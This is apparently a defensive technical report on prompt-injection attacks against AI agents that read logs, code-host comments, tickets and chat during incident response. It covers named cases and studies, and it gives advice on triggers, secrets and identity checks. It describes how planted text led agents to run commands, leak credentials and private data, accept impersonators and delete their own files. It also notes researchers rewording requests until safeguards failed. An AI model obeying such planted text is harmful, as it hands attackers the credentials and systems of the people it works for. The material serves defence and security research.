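The Datadog attack resembles Agentjacking. Datadog issues keys for use in web pages, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them in public. An attacker can use one of these keys to add a log entry that looks like an urgent diagnostic message. When Tenet asked Claude Code to check for errors, it ran the command in the entry and sent out cloud credentials. Claude Code is a general coding agent, so the result doesn't show how Datadog's own agent, Bits, would have behaved.

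In the Sentry attack, the planted text reached Cursor through a second agent, Seer, which Sentry uses to analyse errors. When Cursor queried Sentry about an error, Seer read the false report and returned an analysis that presented the attacker's repair as Seer's own finding. Cursor treated the finding as trusted and ran the code.

An agent's summary of untrusted text is also untrusted, but it is harder to recognise as such. The analysis came from a named product of a reputable company rather than from a field that outsiders are known to fill, and it may have used new wording that a search for the attacker's text would miss. If a designer marks raw error reports as untrusted but accepts another agent's conclusions about them, an attacker can still influence the agent through those conclusions.

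Claims about how many companies are vulnerable to Ghostjacking need the same care as the Agentjacking counts. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by calling half of Fortune 500 companies vulnerable. The nearest figures in the article are market shares, with 42% of those companies using Cloudflare and 48% using Datadog. A company that uses Cloudflare is exposed only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can make changes. Tenet counted 48 organisations with potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-ups, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

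Tenet sells software that watches agents as they run, and its June post calls the agent's runtime "the only place left to catch it". But Tenet also recommends requiring a person to approve every command and blocking outbound network access by default, neither of which requires its product. Tenet says blocking outbound access is enough to stop the attacker's download and the data leak. It would probably not have prevented the DNS change, because the agent made that change through a connection to Cloudflare that the company running the agent had set up on purpose.

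### Who can fix a forged error report

Tenet reported Agentjacking to Sentry on 3 June 2026. Tenet says Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string of text. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* adds that Sentry considers middleware, software between its platform and the agent, the only defense against the attack.

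Sentry has a good case on the key. A browser must hold the key to report a crash, so every visitor can obtain it, and Sentry can't reliably tell a real crash report from one a visitor made up. Removing the key would mean giving up crash reports from browsers. A filter for a single string gives little protection, since an attacker can reword the text.

Sternberg doesn't dispute that the problem is hard for Sentry to fix, but he says this excuses no one. He compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers took a long time to agree on who was responsible for what. Sentry can't see what a customer's agent does with a report once it leaves Sentry's servers. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, doesn't know enough about each customer's business to tell a legitimate package from a malicious one. The Next Web also attributes the flaw to how agents handle outside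 data in general, so support tickets and documentation would carry the same risk.

Even so, Sentry controls how its MCP server presents reports to agents. The server returned the false report in a form that looked identical to Sentry's own template, which helped the planted resolution pass for official guidance. Sentry could label the fields that outsiders can fill in, and it wouldn't need to judge whether any report is genuine. A label would not make an agent obey the trust boundary, but the customer's software could use it to restrict what the agent does next.

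For now, most of the work falls to the customer, who decides which tools the agent has when it reads the reports. Sternberg advises companies to start by mapping where their agents operate, what data they access and how much of that data comes from outside.

### Security triage: a wrong verdict without a command

Planted text can also do harm when the agent never runs a command. Analysts in security operations centres, which monitor for attacks, use language models to sort alerts, summarise incidents and suggest responses. Much of what these models read is records of attacks, which include text the attackers wrote. An attacker can put a message to the model in the same request as the attack, and the company's logging will pass both to the model.

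Pandey and Bhujang measured how often such messages changed a model's verdict. They generated synthetic logs of common attacks, such as attempts to slip commands into a database, and planted text in one field of each. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then labelled each log entry, summarised it or recommended a response, without access to tools. The table gives the share of 120 malicious entries on which the planted text succeeded with no defence in place.

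| Planted text | Labelled benign | Misleading summary | Advised no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| A false claim of authority, such as a note from a security administrator | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged structure, such as a fake end to the log followed by a verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| An order made to look like encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

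As in the AIOpsDoom study, direct orders, the familiar kind of injection, mostly failed. The researchers' simulator, based on earlier findings about prompt injection, had predicted that such orders would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign. The actual figure was zero, so a triage system that passes a test made up of direct orders may still be easy to fool.

Summaries were the most vulnerable output. When forged structure made a summary misleading, the model had usually left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. It almost never explicitly called the entry benign, so a monitor that checked only for wrong labels would have missed most of these failures. Orders disguised as encoded text never produced a misleading summary, which suggests that the model could summarise these attacks properly and that the forged structure caused the failures.

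Simple defences helped but left substantial gaps. They included warning the model that field values are untrusted data, removing suspicious keywords, and restricting the output to a few fixed forms. The average attack success rate, across all kinds of text and all three tasks, fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with restricted output. But a model with restricted output can still choose the wrong answer, and this defence worked less well than the warning alone against false claims of authority. The model labelled 33% of those entries benign with restricted output, compared with 15% with only the warning.

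These rates come from one small, older model reading artificial logs, and they should not be applied to current products. Real log pipelines also shorten and reformat fields, which may or may not destroy a planted sentence. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the same DEF CON conference, Seymour catalogued which attacker-controlled fields survive in a production security log store, then tested whether text in them could steer the agents that read it.

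Seymour, who works at Salesforce, notes that besides causing an agent to miss an attack, planted text can send it to investigate a decoy or keep it from reaching any conclusion. Both use up time while the real attack continues. The poster's abstract gives no rates for these outcomes, but they are cases to test for.

If the agent wrongly labels an attack benign, an analyst may never see the alert. Requiring approval for commands does not prevent this, because there is no command to approve. A designer should therefore treat closing an alert, or lowering its priority, as an action that untrusted text must not cause on its own. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a person review any decision not to escalate, and that the model cite the specific fields that support a benign verdict. The citation is useful only if the system also checks who could have written those fields, since the model might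 otherwise cite the attacker's own note as evidence.

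## Build output and code-host comments

An incident-response agent reads a release's pull requests, the comments on them and the build output to find out what changed. If the repository is public, strangers can write much of this text. Some agents also run inside the code host's automation, where a stranger's post can both start the agent and supply the text it reads.

### Who chooses the words

On GitHub, the largest code host, anyone with an account can comment on a public project or open an issue (a bug report or request). The table lists the main places where an agent can read text written by outsiders.

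| Text | Who chooses the words | Why a designer may overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue titles and bodies | Anyone with an account | They look like ordinary bug reports |
| Pull-request titles | Anyone who proposes a change | A title is short and looks like a label |
| Comments | Anyone who joins the discussion | They can arrive after an engineer has read the thread |
| Hidden markup | Whoever writes the issue or comment | The web page does not display it |
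| Commit messages | The author of each change | Reviewers concentrate on the code |
| Test names | Whoever adds the test | The company's own build system prints them |
| Messages printed during a build | The authors of every package the build uses | They appear in the company's own log |

Text can be hidden in markup because GitHub displays issues and comments as formatted pages, which leave out some of what the author typed. Browsers don't display HTML comments, for example, but an agent that fetches the raw text reads them. Microsoft (2026) found an instruction hidden this way in an issue on a public repository. An engineer who reads an issue and then hands it to an agent may therefore be passing on text they never saw.

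Anthropic's GitHub Action for Claude Code, a ready-made step that customers add to GitHub's automation, strips HTML comments, invisible characters, image descriptions and other hidden markup before the model reads the text. Anthropic warns that new ways to hide text may emerge, and recommends reviewing the raw content of anything an outside contributor writes.

Build output is harder to trace to an author than a comment is. A build log mixes messages from the build system, the company's tests and every package the project installs, and most lines don't show who wrote them. A package's author can make the package print any sentence during installation. If the workflow tests outside contributions, a stranger can also propose a change that adds a test whose name is a sentence, and the log may show that name before anyone merges the change.

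A pull request can contain files that configure the agent. According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), Claude Code's action read its list of MCP servers from the pull request. The pull request's author could use that list to run code and steal secrets without having to manipulate the model. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) records that version 1.0.74 fixed this by restoring the configuration from the branch the pull request would merge into.

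### How a post starts an agent

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation system, runs a workflow when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an issue. A workflow is a file that lists jobs, and GitHub runs each job on a machine called a runner, which is usually temporary. According to Microsoft, the runner may receive the repository's contents, the issue's text and several credentials, such as a repository token, cloud credentials and keys for publishing software. The job puts the issue's text into an AI agent's prompt or has the agent fetch it, and the agent then works with the tools the workflow allows.

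Engineers designed this system for scripts, which follow the same steps whatever an issue says, not for agents. Jobs often keep credentials in environment variables, which programs in the job can read, so an agent with a shell or a file-reading tool may be able to read them too. Even a job that only sorts issues usually holds one secret, the model's API key.

By default, GitHub withholds secrets when a pull request comes from a fork, a separate copy of the repository that usually belongs to an outsider. Some repositories use a trigger that supplies the secrets anyway, and the default does not protect workflows that start from issues or comments. Aikido, a security company, found the same problem on GitLab, another code host, where agents processed outsiders' text while holding powerful tokens.

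Microsoft also observed what it believes was an attacker testing such an attack on a copy of a large documentation project. Whenever someone filed an issue, the project's workflow ran an AI bot that could search and read files and open pull requests. An issue disguised as a request for "diagnostic telemetry" led the bot to open a pull request that added hidden code to a page. If anyone had merged the change, the page would have sent visitors' login sessions to the attacker. The pull request would have come from the project's own bot, which might have made a reviewer less suspicious.

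### Comment and Control: stolen keys posted on GitHub

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described an attack called Comment and Control, in which GitHub carries both the attacker's instructions and the stolen data. Guan first found it in an Anthropic agent, then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to confirm it in two other agents. The table draws on Guan's post, republished as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026), and on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, which also reports what Google changed.

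| Agent | Text it read | Authority it held | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull-request title | Unrestricted tools and all the job's environment variables | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Blocked one shell command and updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title, body and comments | Posting to issues, in a job that held the model's key | Gemini API key | Added warnings to the system prompt but left the tools unchanged |
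| GitHub Copilot Agent | Issue body, including a hidden HTML comment | Running shell commands and pushing code | Four credentials | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

The first two agents started automatically. Copilot started only when someone assigned the issue to it, but that person saw an ordinary debugging request because the rest of the text was in the hidden comment.

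GitHub had also given Copilot three protections outside the model, and all three failed. It removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell but not from other running programs, where the shell could still read them. A scanner checked for text in the format of known keys, but the agent had encoded its output. A firewall limited which sites the agent could contact, but it had to allow GitHub itself, so the agent could send the credentials out in an ordinary code push. An incident-response agent that posts to tickets or chat has a similar permitted channel.

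Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent critical but told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic's fix blocked the command that had revealed the keys. Guan objected that other commands could reach the same data, and argued that a workflow should instead list the few tools its agent needs.

A later discovery by Microsoft supports Guan's objection. In Anthropic's more general Claude Code action, the shell ran in isolation with secrets removed, but the file-reading tool ran without that isolation and could still read the API key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, two weeks after Guan's post, and on 5 May Anthropic blocked access to the files involved.

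A company that waits for security alerts might have missed Comment and Control. VibecodedThis reported in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* that none of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that many scanning tools rely on.

### GitLost: a leak through read access

An agent can leak data without shell access or permission to change code. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes an attack by the security company Noma on GitHub Agentic Workflows, which let teams instruct an AI agent in ordinary language. The targeted workflow started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent read the issue's title and body, and could post a comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

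Noma disguised its issue as a request from a sales executive. After an automatic rule assigned the issue, the agent fetched a README file from a private test repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but Noma kept rewording the request until they failed.

Noma calls this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, whereas Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to the workflow's configuration. Both views are defensible. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workflow can't read other repositories unless the customer supplies a personal access token that covers them. But once the customer had supplied one, GitHub's safeguards did not stop the agent from publishing what it read.

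The month before, GitHub had made these tokens less necessary by letting teams run the agent on the token built into GitHub Actions (*Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token*, 2026). GitHub says the built-in token can't access other repositories, so an agent with only that token could not have leaked the private file.

GitHub has a filter that keeps untrusted text from the agent, but GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* states that the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories, so workflows that need several repositories remain exposed. The system tracks which data came from a private repository but does not yet stop an agent from posting it in public.

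### Novee: trusting what an earlier step left behind

Elad Meged of Novee, another security company, stole secrets from repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, where the companies' own coding agents were running in default configurations (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). A single issue from a stranger was enough to start an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

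The attacks exploited points where one stage of a workflow passes material to a stage with more authority, which treats the material as safe. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* describes how an attacker could create a file during one agent's run that influenced a second agent in OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues. A fresh prompt doesn't protect the second agent if it works in the same folder. A designer can give each agent a clean workspace and treat any file that an earlier agent wrote as untrusted text.

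Google's Gemini CLI could read credentials from the program that had started it, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. Google described the possible result as "supply chain compromises", in which an attacker alters software that other people install. According to Anthropic's analysis, quoted by SecurityBrief US, the repository's token and any other secrets in the job were at risk. All three companies released mitigations, but these don't fix workflows that customers configured themselves. Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations, though it is unclear how many an attacker could exploit.

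### Error messages that recommend a command

Programs often print an error and a command meant to fix it. An attacker can exploit this by writing a false error message into an issue, or by publishing software that prints a real one.

Cline, an open-source coding agent, had an issue-sorting workflow that any GitHub user could start. Willison (2026) explains that an issue's title could be written to look like a tool error and tell the agent to install a helper package before continuing. Khan's *Clinejection* includes a log of Claude Opus 4.5 issuing the installation command, and describes how an attacker could then reach the system that publishes Cline's releases. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that someone exploited a misconfiguration in Cline's workflows on 17 February. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, also got Claude Code to run commands from an issue by making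 its text look like the error from a failed attempt to read the issue.

The program that runs the agent's tools can catch some of these forgeries. It can detect whether a call failed and report that separately from the text the call returned. If the call succeeded but the text contains an error message, that message came from whoever wrote the text.

That check would not have stopped the attack that Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (2026). They asked Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running. The agent installed the project's packages and tried to use the software, which stopped and displayed an error with an instruction to run a set-up command first. The agent ran the command, and the set-up script fetched a value from a DNS record that the attacker controlled and executed it. This gave the attacker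 remote control of the developer's machine and access to any keys stored there.

The error was real, since the software did need the set-up command. Nothing in the message was addressed to a model. The malicious command was not in the repository, so scanning the files would not have found it. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a set-up command will run, including any scripts and anything those scripts download. However, the attacker can still change the downloaded part after someone has checked it.

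Hall and Engelbrecht report no success rate, and a developer who asks an agent to run a stranger's project has already accepted some risk. But an incident-response agent could face the same choice when a routine package update breaks a build and the new version prints a command to fix it. If the agent runs the command on the build machine, the command has that machine's credentials. The package's author is not a principal, so the agent can use the message in its diagnosis but should not run the command because of the message alone.

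### A permission check that trusted any app

Restricting who can start a workflow works only if the check identifies people correctly. By default, Claude Code's action is meant to start only for people with write access (permission to change the repository's code). In January 2026 RyotaK found that the check also accepted every GitHub App, an automated account that lets other software act on GitHub. It approved any username with the ending that marks an app, without looking up the app's permissions.

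Administrators choose which apps to install on their repositories, but an app can open issues in any public repository, including ones that have not installed it. Anyone can create an app, so a stranger could start the agent by posting through their own.

Only one of the action's two modes also checked that the sender was human. Anthropic used the other mode in the repository that holds the action's own code. By default, the agent could change code, issues and workflow files, so an attacker could have altered the action and, through it, the projects that depend on it. Four days after RyotaK reported the flaw, Anthropic fixed it by barring apps by default from starting the agent.

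A check on the sender can fail if someone else changes the text afterwards. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent and gave it a token that could edit issues. RyotaK showed that an attacker who obtained that token could rewrite a trusted engineer's issue before a more powerful agent read it. The check would still pass because the engineer had opened the issue. Anthropic's action now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow starts.

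That protection also had a gap. In *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, Jha found in August that the action checked the sender of one event but could take its cutoff time from a later event. A collaborator who could manage issues but not change code could therefore move the cutoff and get the agent to read a comment posted after a maintainer had authorised the run.

In Jha's test, the maintainer had asked the agent to copy the latest release-approval value from the discussion into a file. The late comment contained a value but no instruction, and the agent saved the value and pushed the change. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity, and Jha knew of no confirmed fix as of 24 August. Jha recommends that the event that authorises a run should also determine which text the agent may read.

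### Choosing triggers, fields and secrets

Only people who already have authority to change code or infrastructure, or a specific system event such as a failed deployment, should be able to start an agent that can make those changes. If other software needs to start it, the designer can list each permitted account by name. Labels and assignments need the same care as comments. In GitLost, an automatic rule assigned the issue, so the assignment did not mean that a person had looked at it.

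An agent that sorts public issues has to read strangers' text, so its safety depends on limiting what it can do. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, advises against letting people without write access trigger the Claude Code action.

Next, the designer has to decide which text reaches the model. Leaving an issue's title and body out of the prompt doesn't help if the agent can fetch them with a tool. The filter in GitHub's Agentic Workflows covers what the agent fetches, and removes items whose authors fall below a chosen level of trust. GitHub describes four levels:

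- **Merged** admits only merged pull requests and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them.
- **Approved** adds text from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, and is the default for public repositories.
- **Unapproved** adds text from contributors, including first-time ones.
- **None** admits everyone except blocked users, and is in effect the default for private repositories.

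GitHub's example of a maintenance agent lowers the level from the default to unapproved, because the agent would otherwise miss issues from outside contributors. In a private repository, every item counts as approved, including an error message that an employee pasted from a customer's email. Maintainers can also approve a single item with a label or, if they enable the feature, an emoji reaction. GitHub's documentation describes a check on who added the reaction but none on who added the label, and collaborators who can't change code may be able to add labels.

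The trust levels depend on who wrote an item and whether someone merged it, so they don't work for a build log, which has many authors. A designer can treat the whole log as untrusted and get facts such as which step failed and its exit code directly from the build system. Test names should also be treated as untrusted, since the author of a proposed change may have chosen them.

To protect secrets, Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", which allows a workflow at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change something or communicate externally. The GitLost workflow had all three, although its agent could only read files and post comments. Microsoft also advises giving each workflow its own key with the fewest permissions it needs, and watching for unusual use. *Under the hood* (2026) sets out GitHub's design principles for agentic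 workflows, which include not trusting agents with secrets and vetting everything they write.

For example, a company might use an agent to diagnose failed deployments. The deployment system would start the agent, and comments and labels could not. The agent would receive the failed step, the exit code, the log and a read-only token limited to the deployment's repository, and it would write its diagnosis to an internal ticket. The credentials for deploying or rolling back would stay in a separate job that the agent can't start, in keeping with designs that separate reading from acting.

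## Tickets, chat and runbooks: text that may carry a real order

A designer can treat every line of a log as evidence, because nobody with authority gives orders by writing to a log. Tickets and chat are harder because some messages are real orders. During an outage, the on-call engineer may type "roll back checkout to release 411" in the incident channel and expect the agent to do it. But customers, contractors and monitoring bots can post in the same places, and colleagues paste in commands they only want to discuss. The agent has to act on some of this text to be useful to the engineer, but if it obeyed all of it, anyone who can post could operate the company's systems.

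Agents don't sort these messages reliably by themselves. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a command shell and access to the chat service Discord, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look openly harmful. When one researcher claimed to be short of time, an agent handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher. The study looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often they occur. Its agents were personal assistants, but an incident-response agent in a busy channel must also decide whom to obey.

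### Telling an order from a mention

Five questions separate an order from text that merely contains a command:

1. Did the platform authenticate the sender? The chat or ticket system has to supply the ID of the account that posted the message.
2. May that sender order this action on this system? The engineer on call for checkout might have authority to restart it but not to touch the payments database.
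3. Did the sender address the agent? A direct message or a mention of the agent's account counts, but a remark to a colleague does not.
4. Is the message about this incident? An order that the agent finds in last month's thread has lapsed, even if the right person gave it.
5. Did the sender write the command, or paste, forward or quote it?

Ordinary software can check which account sent a message, what permissions that account has, whether the message mentions the agent and whether it was posted in the incident channel, all without using the model. Checking who wrote the text is harder. Chat systems mark some quotations and forwarded messages, but a command that an engineer copied from a web page looks the same as one the engineer typed.

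The engineer's words around a pasted command help show whether it is an order. "Run this" is an order, though the engineer may not have read the command closely, while "Could this be the fix?" only raises it for discussion. The easiest way to avoid the problem is for orders to name an action and a target, such as rolling checkout back to release 411, so that the agent never has to copy a command from a message. If the agent must run a pasted command, the engineer should approve the exact text separately.

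Even a message from an engineer's own session can be written by someone else. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that opened Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, with an attacker's text already in the chat. A single click ran that text with the signed-in user's access, and Rovo showed no warning that it came from outside. Atlassian has since fixed the flaw. An agent that accepts pre-filled text should at least wait for the user to read it and press send.

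### Taking identity from the platform

An agent must identify a message's sender from the data the platform attaches to it, never from the message's words. If a message reads "SRE says to restart the database," the agent knows only that someone typed those words. A site reliability engineer (SRE) who wants a restart can order it from their own account.

According to Slack's *message event*, each message an app receives includes IDs for the user, workspace and channel. The displayed name is much weaker evidence of who sent the message, because an app with the permission described in Slack's *chat:write.customize scope* can choose the name and picture it posts under.

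Shapira and colleagues tested what happens when an agent relies on the displayed name. A researcher changed their Discord name to match the agent's owner's. In the channel where they had been talking, the agent noticed that the user ID was wrong and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. There it accepted the name, deleted its memory and configuration files on request, and gave the impostor administrative access.

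Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. That would help, but the model would still have to compare the IDs, and in this test it did so in one channel but not the other. A program that compares the IDs before the message reaches the model would behave the same way in both. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one of them found this method, so a few failed attempts are weak evidence that an agent is safe.

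An agent can also mistake who is giving an order when the message comes from another platform. ServiceNow, which makes ticketing software used by many companies, lets employees reach its chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams by linking their outside account to an internal one. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni reported a flaw in this linking step and named it BodySnatcher. For some connections meant for AI agents, the link required only an email address and a secret that was the same for every customer. An outsider with the secret could pose as an administrator and direct an AI agent with the administrator's rights. ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week. An agent that takes orders across such a link needs proof that the person signed in, and AppOmni recommends requiring multi-factor authentication to link accounts.

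### Customers, guests, bots and stolen accounts

A customer who files a ticket may have a real account and a real fault to report, but is not a principal. The agent can use the ticket as evidence of what went wrong, but should treat any repair the customer proposes as an untrusted suggestion.

Some tickets start as email, which makes their authors harder to identify. Snyk's *Cursor Jira MCP vulnerability explained* (2025) credits Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs with showing that a malicious ticket in Jira, Atlassian's ticket system, could compromise the coding agent Cursor. In the attack it describes, an email to the support team becomes a Jira ticket that a developer later asks Cursor to work on, so the attacker needs no Jira account. A designer should check whom the ticket system records as the author of tickets that start as email. If it records the integration that created the ticket, a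 rule that trusts internal accounts will also trust any ticket created from an email.

Authentication is not enough to decide whether an agent should act on a message. Companies give guest accounts to contractors and clients, and the platform can identify which guest posted, but guests usually have no authority over production. A list of the people who may order each action excludes guests by default.

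An agent should trust bots more narrowly. A monitoring bot may have authority to start an investigation, but its ID is no reason to trust any outsider's words that it quotes in an alert.

A stolen account can pass every check. In a hypothetical example from Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger's *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an attacker takes over the email account of a company's business partner and files a feature request with hidden instructions. When a product manager uses an AI tool to reply, the tool adds a malicious link to every open Jira issue.

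Asking a suspicious account to confirm its order doesn't help if an attacker controls the account. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher emailed two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.6, and claimed to be their owner, locked out by an impostor. The agents rightly refused to take orders from the email. But they then asked the owner's Discord account, which the email described as stolen, and accepted an assurance that an attacker in control of the account would also have given.

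The agents also rejected every other proof of identity the researcher offered, so an owner who had lost the account could not have regained control through them. Companies can avoid both problems if, before an incident begins, they choose a second way to confirm orders, such as a prompt in the paging system, which has its own sign-in.

Messages can also change after they are posted. Slack attaches the editor's ID and the time to an edited message, but the original text is no longer available. An agent that rereads a thread could therefore find a different release number in an order it has already checked. It should keep a copy of the text it checked and check any edit as if it were a new message. This protection matters even more in ticket systems that let one person rewrite another's description, as GitHub did in RyotaK's attack on a trusted engineer's issue.

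### Attacks through tickets and chat

In June 2025, Waizel and colleagues at the security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack on a company that used Atlassian's MCP server. An outsider filed a ticket through the company's public support portal. A support engineer had Claude process the ticket, and the model used the engineer's permissions to follow instructions in it. It wrote internal data back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

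General Analysis described a similar attack on Supabase, a database service, the following month. In its scenario, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets (summarised in Willison, 2025). Cursor's connection to the database bypasses the rules that limit which rows each user can read, so instructions in a customer's ticket could lead Cursor to read private data.

AppOmni found that an attacker could also turn ServiceNow's agents against their users, even with the product's prompt injection protection switched on. The attacker, who could create tickets but could not read other people's tickets, planted instructions in a new one. When an administrator triggered an agent that read this ticket, that agent enlisted a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. AppOmni explains that, by default, these agents have the privileges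 of whoever started the job, regardless of who wrote the text they read.

All three attacks relied on that default. Each access check confirmed that the engineer, developer or administrator could see the data, but didn't test whether the ticket's author was allowed to order the agent to fetch it. When an engineer with broad access starts an incident-response agent, the agent faces the same risk each time it opens a ticket. In all three attacks the data left through a ticket or database field that the attacker could read, so an agent should write its findings where the ticket's author can't see them.

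An agent that searches chat can pick up instructions from people its user has never spoken to. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a 2024 attack by someone with an account in the victim's workspace. The attacker planted instructions in a public channel that had no other members. When a user asked Slack AI about a key stored in a private channel, it retrieved the key along with the attacker's instructions and produced a link that would send the key to the attacker if the user clicked it.

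Slack AI's answer cited only the private channel, so the user could not see where the link had come from. A company investigating such an attack needs a log of every message the agent retrieved, because the model's citations may omit the attacker's message. The planted message would have failed two of the checks for an order, since its author had no authority over the user's request and had posted it in an unrelated channel.

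### What the vendors changed

Slack at first called the evidence insufficient and pointed out that all members are meant to be able to search public channels. It announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

Supabase wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, though no customer had reported a leak through MCP. Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data. An incident-response agent can't fully comply because the fault is in production, but it can often work from logs and metrics without access to customer tables.

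Supabase also offers a read-only mode and a setting that confines the agent to one project. It recommends both, and its dashboard includes them in the connection address it generates. A customer who writes the address by hand and leaves out both settings gives the agent write access to every project in the organisation. Read-only mode would not stop an agent from reading private data and revealing it in an answer.

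ServiceNow told AppOmni that its agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. Customers therefore have to make AppOmni's recommended changes themselves, which include requiring a person to supervise powerful tools and separating the agents that have those tools from the agents that read tickets.

Atlassian likewise leaves much of the work to its customers. Its documentation still warns that MCP clients act with the user's existing permissions, and advises people to review high-impact changes before confirming them. PromptArmor reported a separate problem with Atlassian's Rovo in May 2026. Hidden instructions in a file could make Rovo send Jira tickets and internal documents to an attacker's website without asking the user, even with web search turned off. Support tickets could carry the same instructions. Rovo was still vulnerable on 5 August, according to PromptArmor's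 *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*.

### Runbooks as reviewed procedures

A runbook is written to be followed, so the agent can't treat its commands as mere evidence. Its authority should come from the people who reviewed it, not from the word "runbook" in a page's title. If every employee can edit the company wiki and the agent follows whatever it finds there, every employee can get the agent to do anything it is able to do.

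Shapira and colleagues showed how someone can take over an agent through an editable document. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The document was on a site where the researcher could still edit it, and the researcher later added "holidays" with special rules and a list of banned members. The agent followed these additions. It tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

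The agent had saved a link to the document rather than a fixed version, so each of the researcher's edits took effect immediately. Version pinning prevents this. The company keeps its runbooks in a repository where the service's owners must approve each change. Software computes a fingerprint from the approved file's contents, and the agent loads only a file that matches it. If someone edits the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the agent doesn't use the new text until the owners approve it. Shapira and colleagues did not test a pinned document, so the argument for pinning is based on how it works, not on a measured result.

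Pinning a runbook also preserves its mistakes. A runbook that was correct in March may name a server that the company retired in June. Bilal and colleagues warn that even unclear manuals can lead to changes that affect a service's availability. Each runbook therefore needs an owner and an expiry date. After that date, the agent can still cite the runbook in a diagnosis but should not carry out its steps until the owner renews it. A major change to the service should end the approval early.

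The agent also has to find the right document. Atlassian gives the example of an agent that could confuse two tools called "Safe Operation Guide" and "Safe Operations Guide", one of them malicious. If a fixed table maps each type of alert to a runbook's ID, the agent doesn't have to search by title, and a link inside an alert can't determine which runbook it uses.

A runbook number in a log entry doesn't prove that a command is approved, because whoever wrote the entry could have made the number up. Looking it up exposes invented numbers like LogJack's, but an attacker who knows a real one could put it next to a malicious command. Even when the number is real, the agent should ignore the command in the log and read the approved runbook. It should also check that the runbook applies, using measurements the attacker can't easily alter, since following a genuine shutdown procedure would do harm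 if the service was healthy.

### One chat thread, judged message by message

Suppose the checkout service starts failing after release 412, and the company opens a channel for the incident. Ruth is on call for checkout and has the authority to order a restart or rollback. Owen works on the payments database. The table lists all the channel's messages in the order they appear.

| What appears in the channel | Judgement |
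|---|---|
| The monitoring bot reports a rise in errors and quotes a failed request, which recommends installing an older web server. | The bot may start an investigation. An outsider wrote the recommendation, so it is only evidence. |
| Ruth mentions the agent and asks it to find the cause. | This is an order to investigate. It does not authorise a repair. |
| Owen tells Ruth that he fixed a similar error last month by restarting the payments database, and pastes the command. | This is a mention. Owen was talking to Ruth about a past incident, but the agent can check whether the database is at fault again. |
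| The support bot posts a customer's email, which claims that "SRE says to turn off the firewall". | This is not an order. The bot's ID is genuine, but the customer wrote the words. |
| A contractor with a guest account mentions the agent and asks it to restart checkout. | The platform authenticated the contractor, who has no authority to order a restart. The agent can pass the request to Ruth. |
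| An account with Ruth's name and photo, but a different user ID, tells the agent to roll back immediately. | This is not an order, and the agent should report a possible impersonation. |
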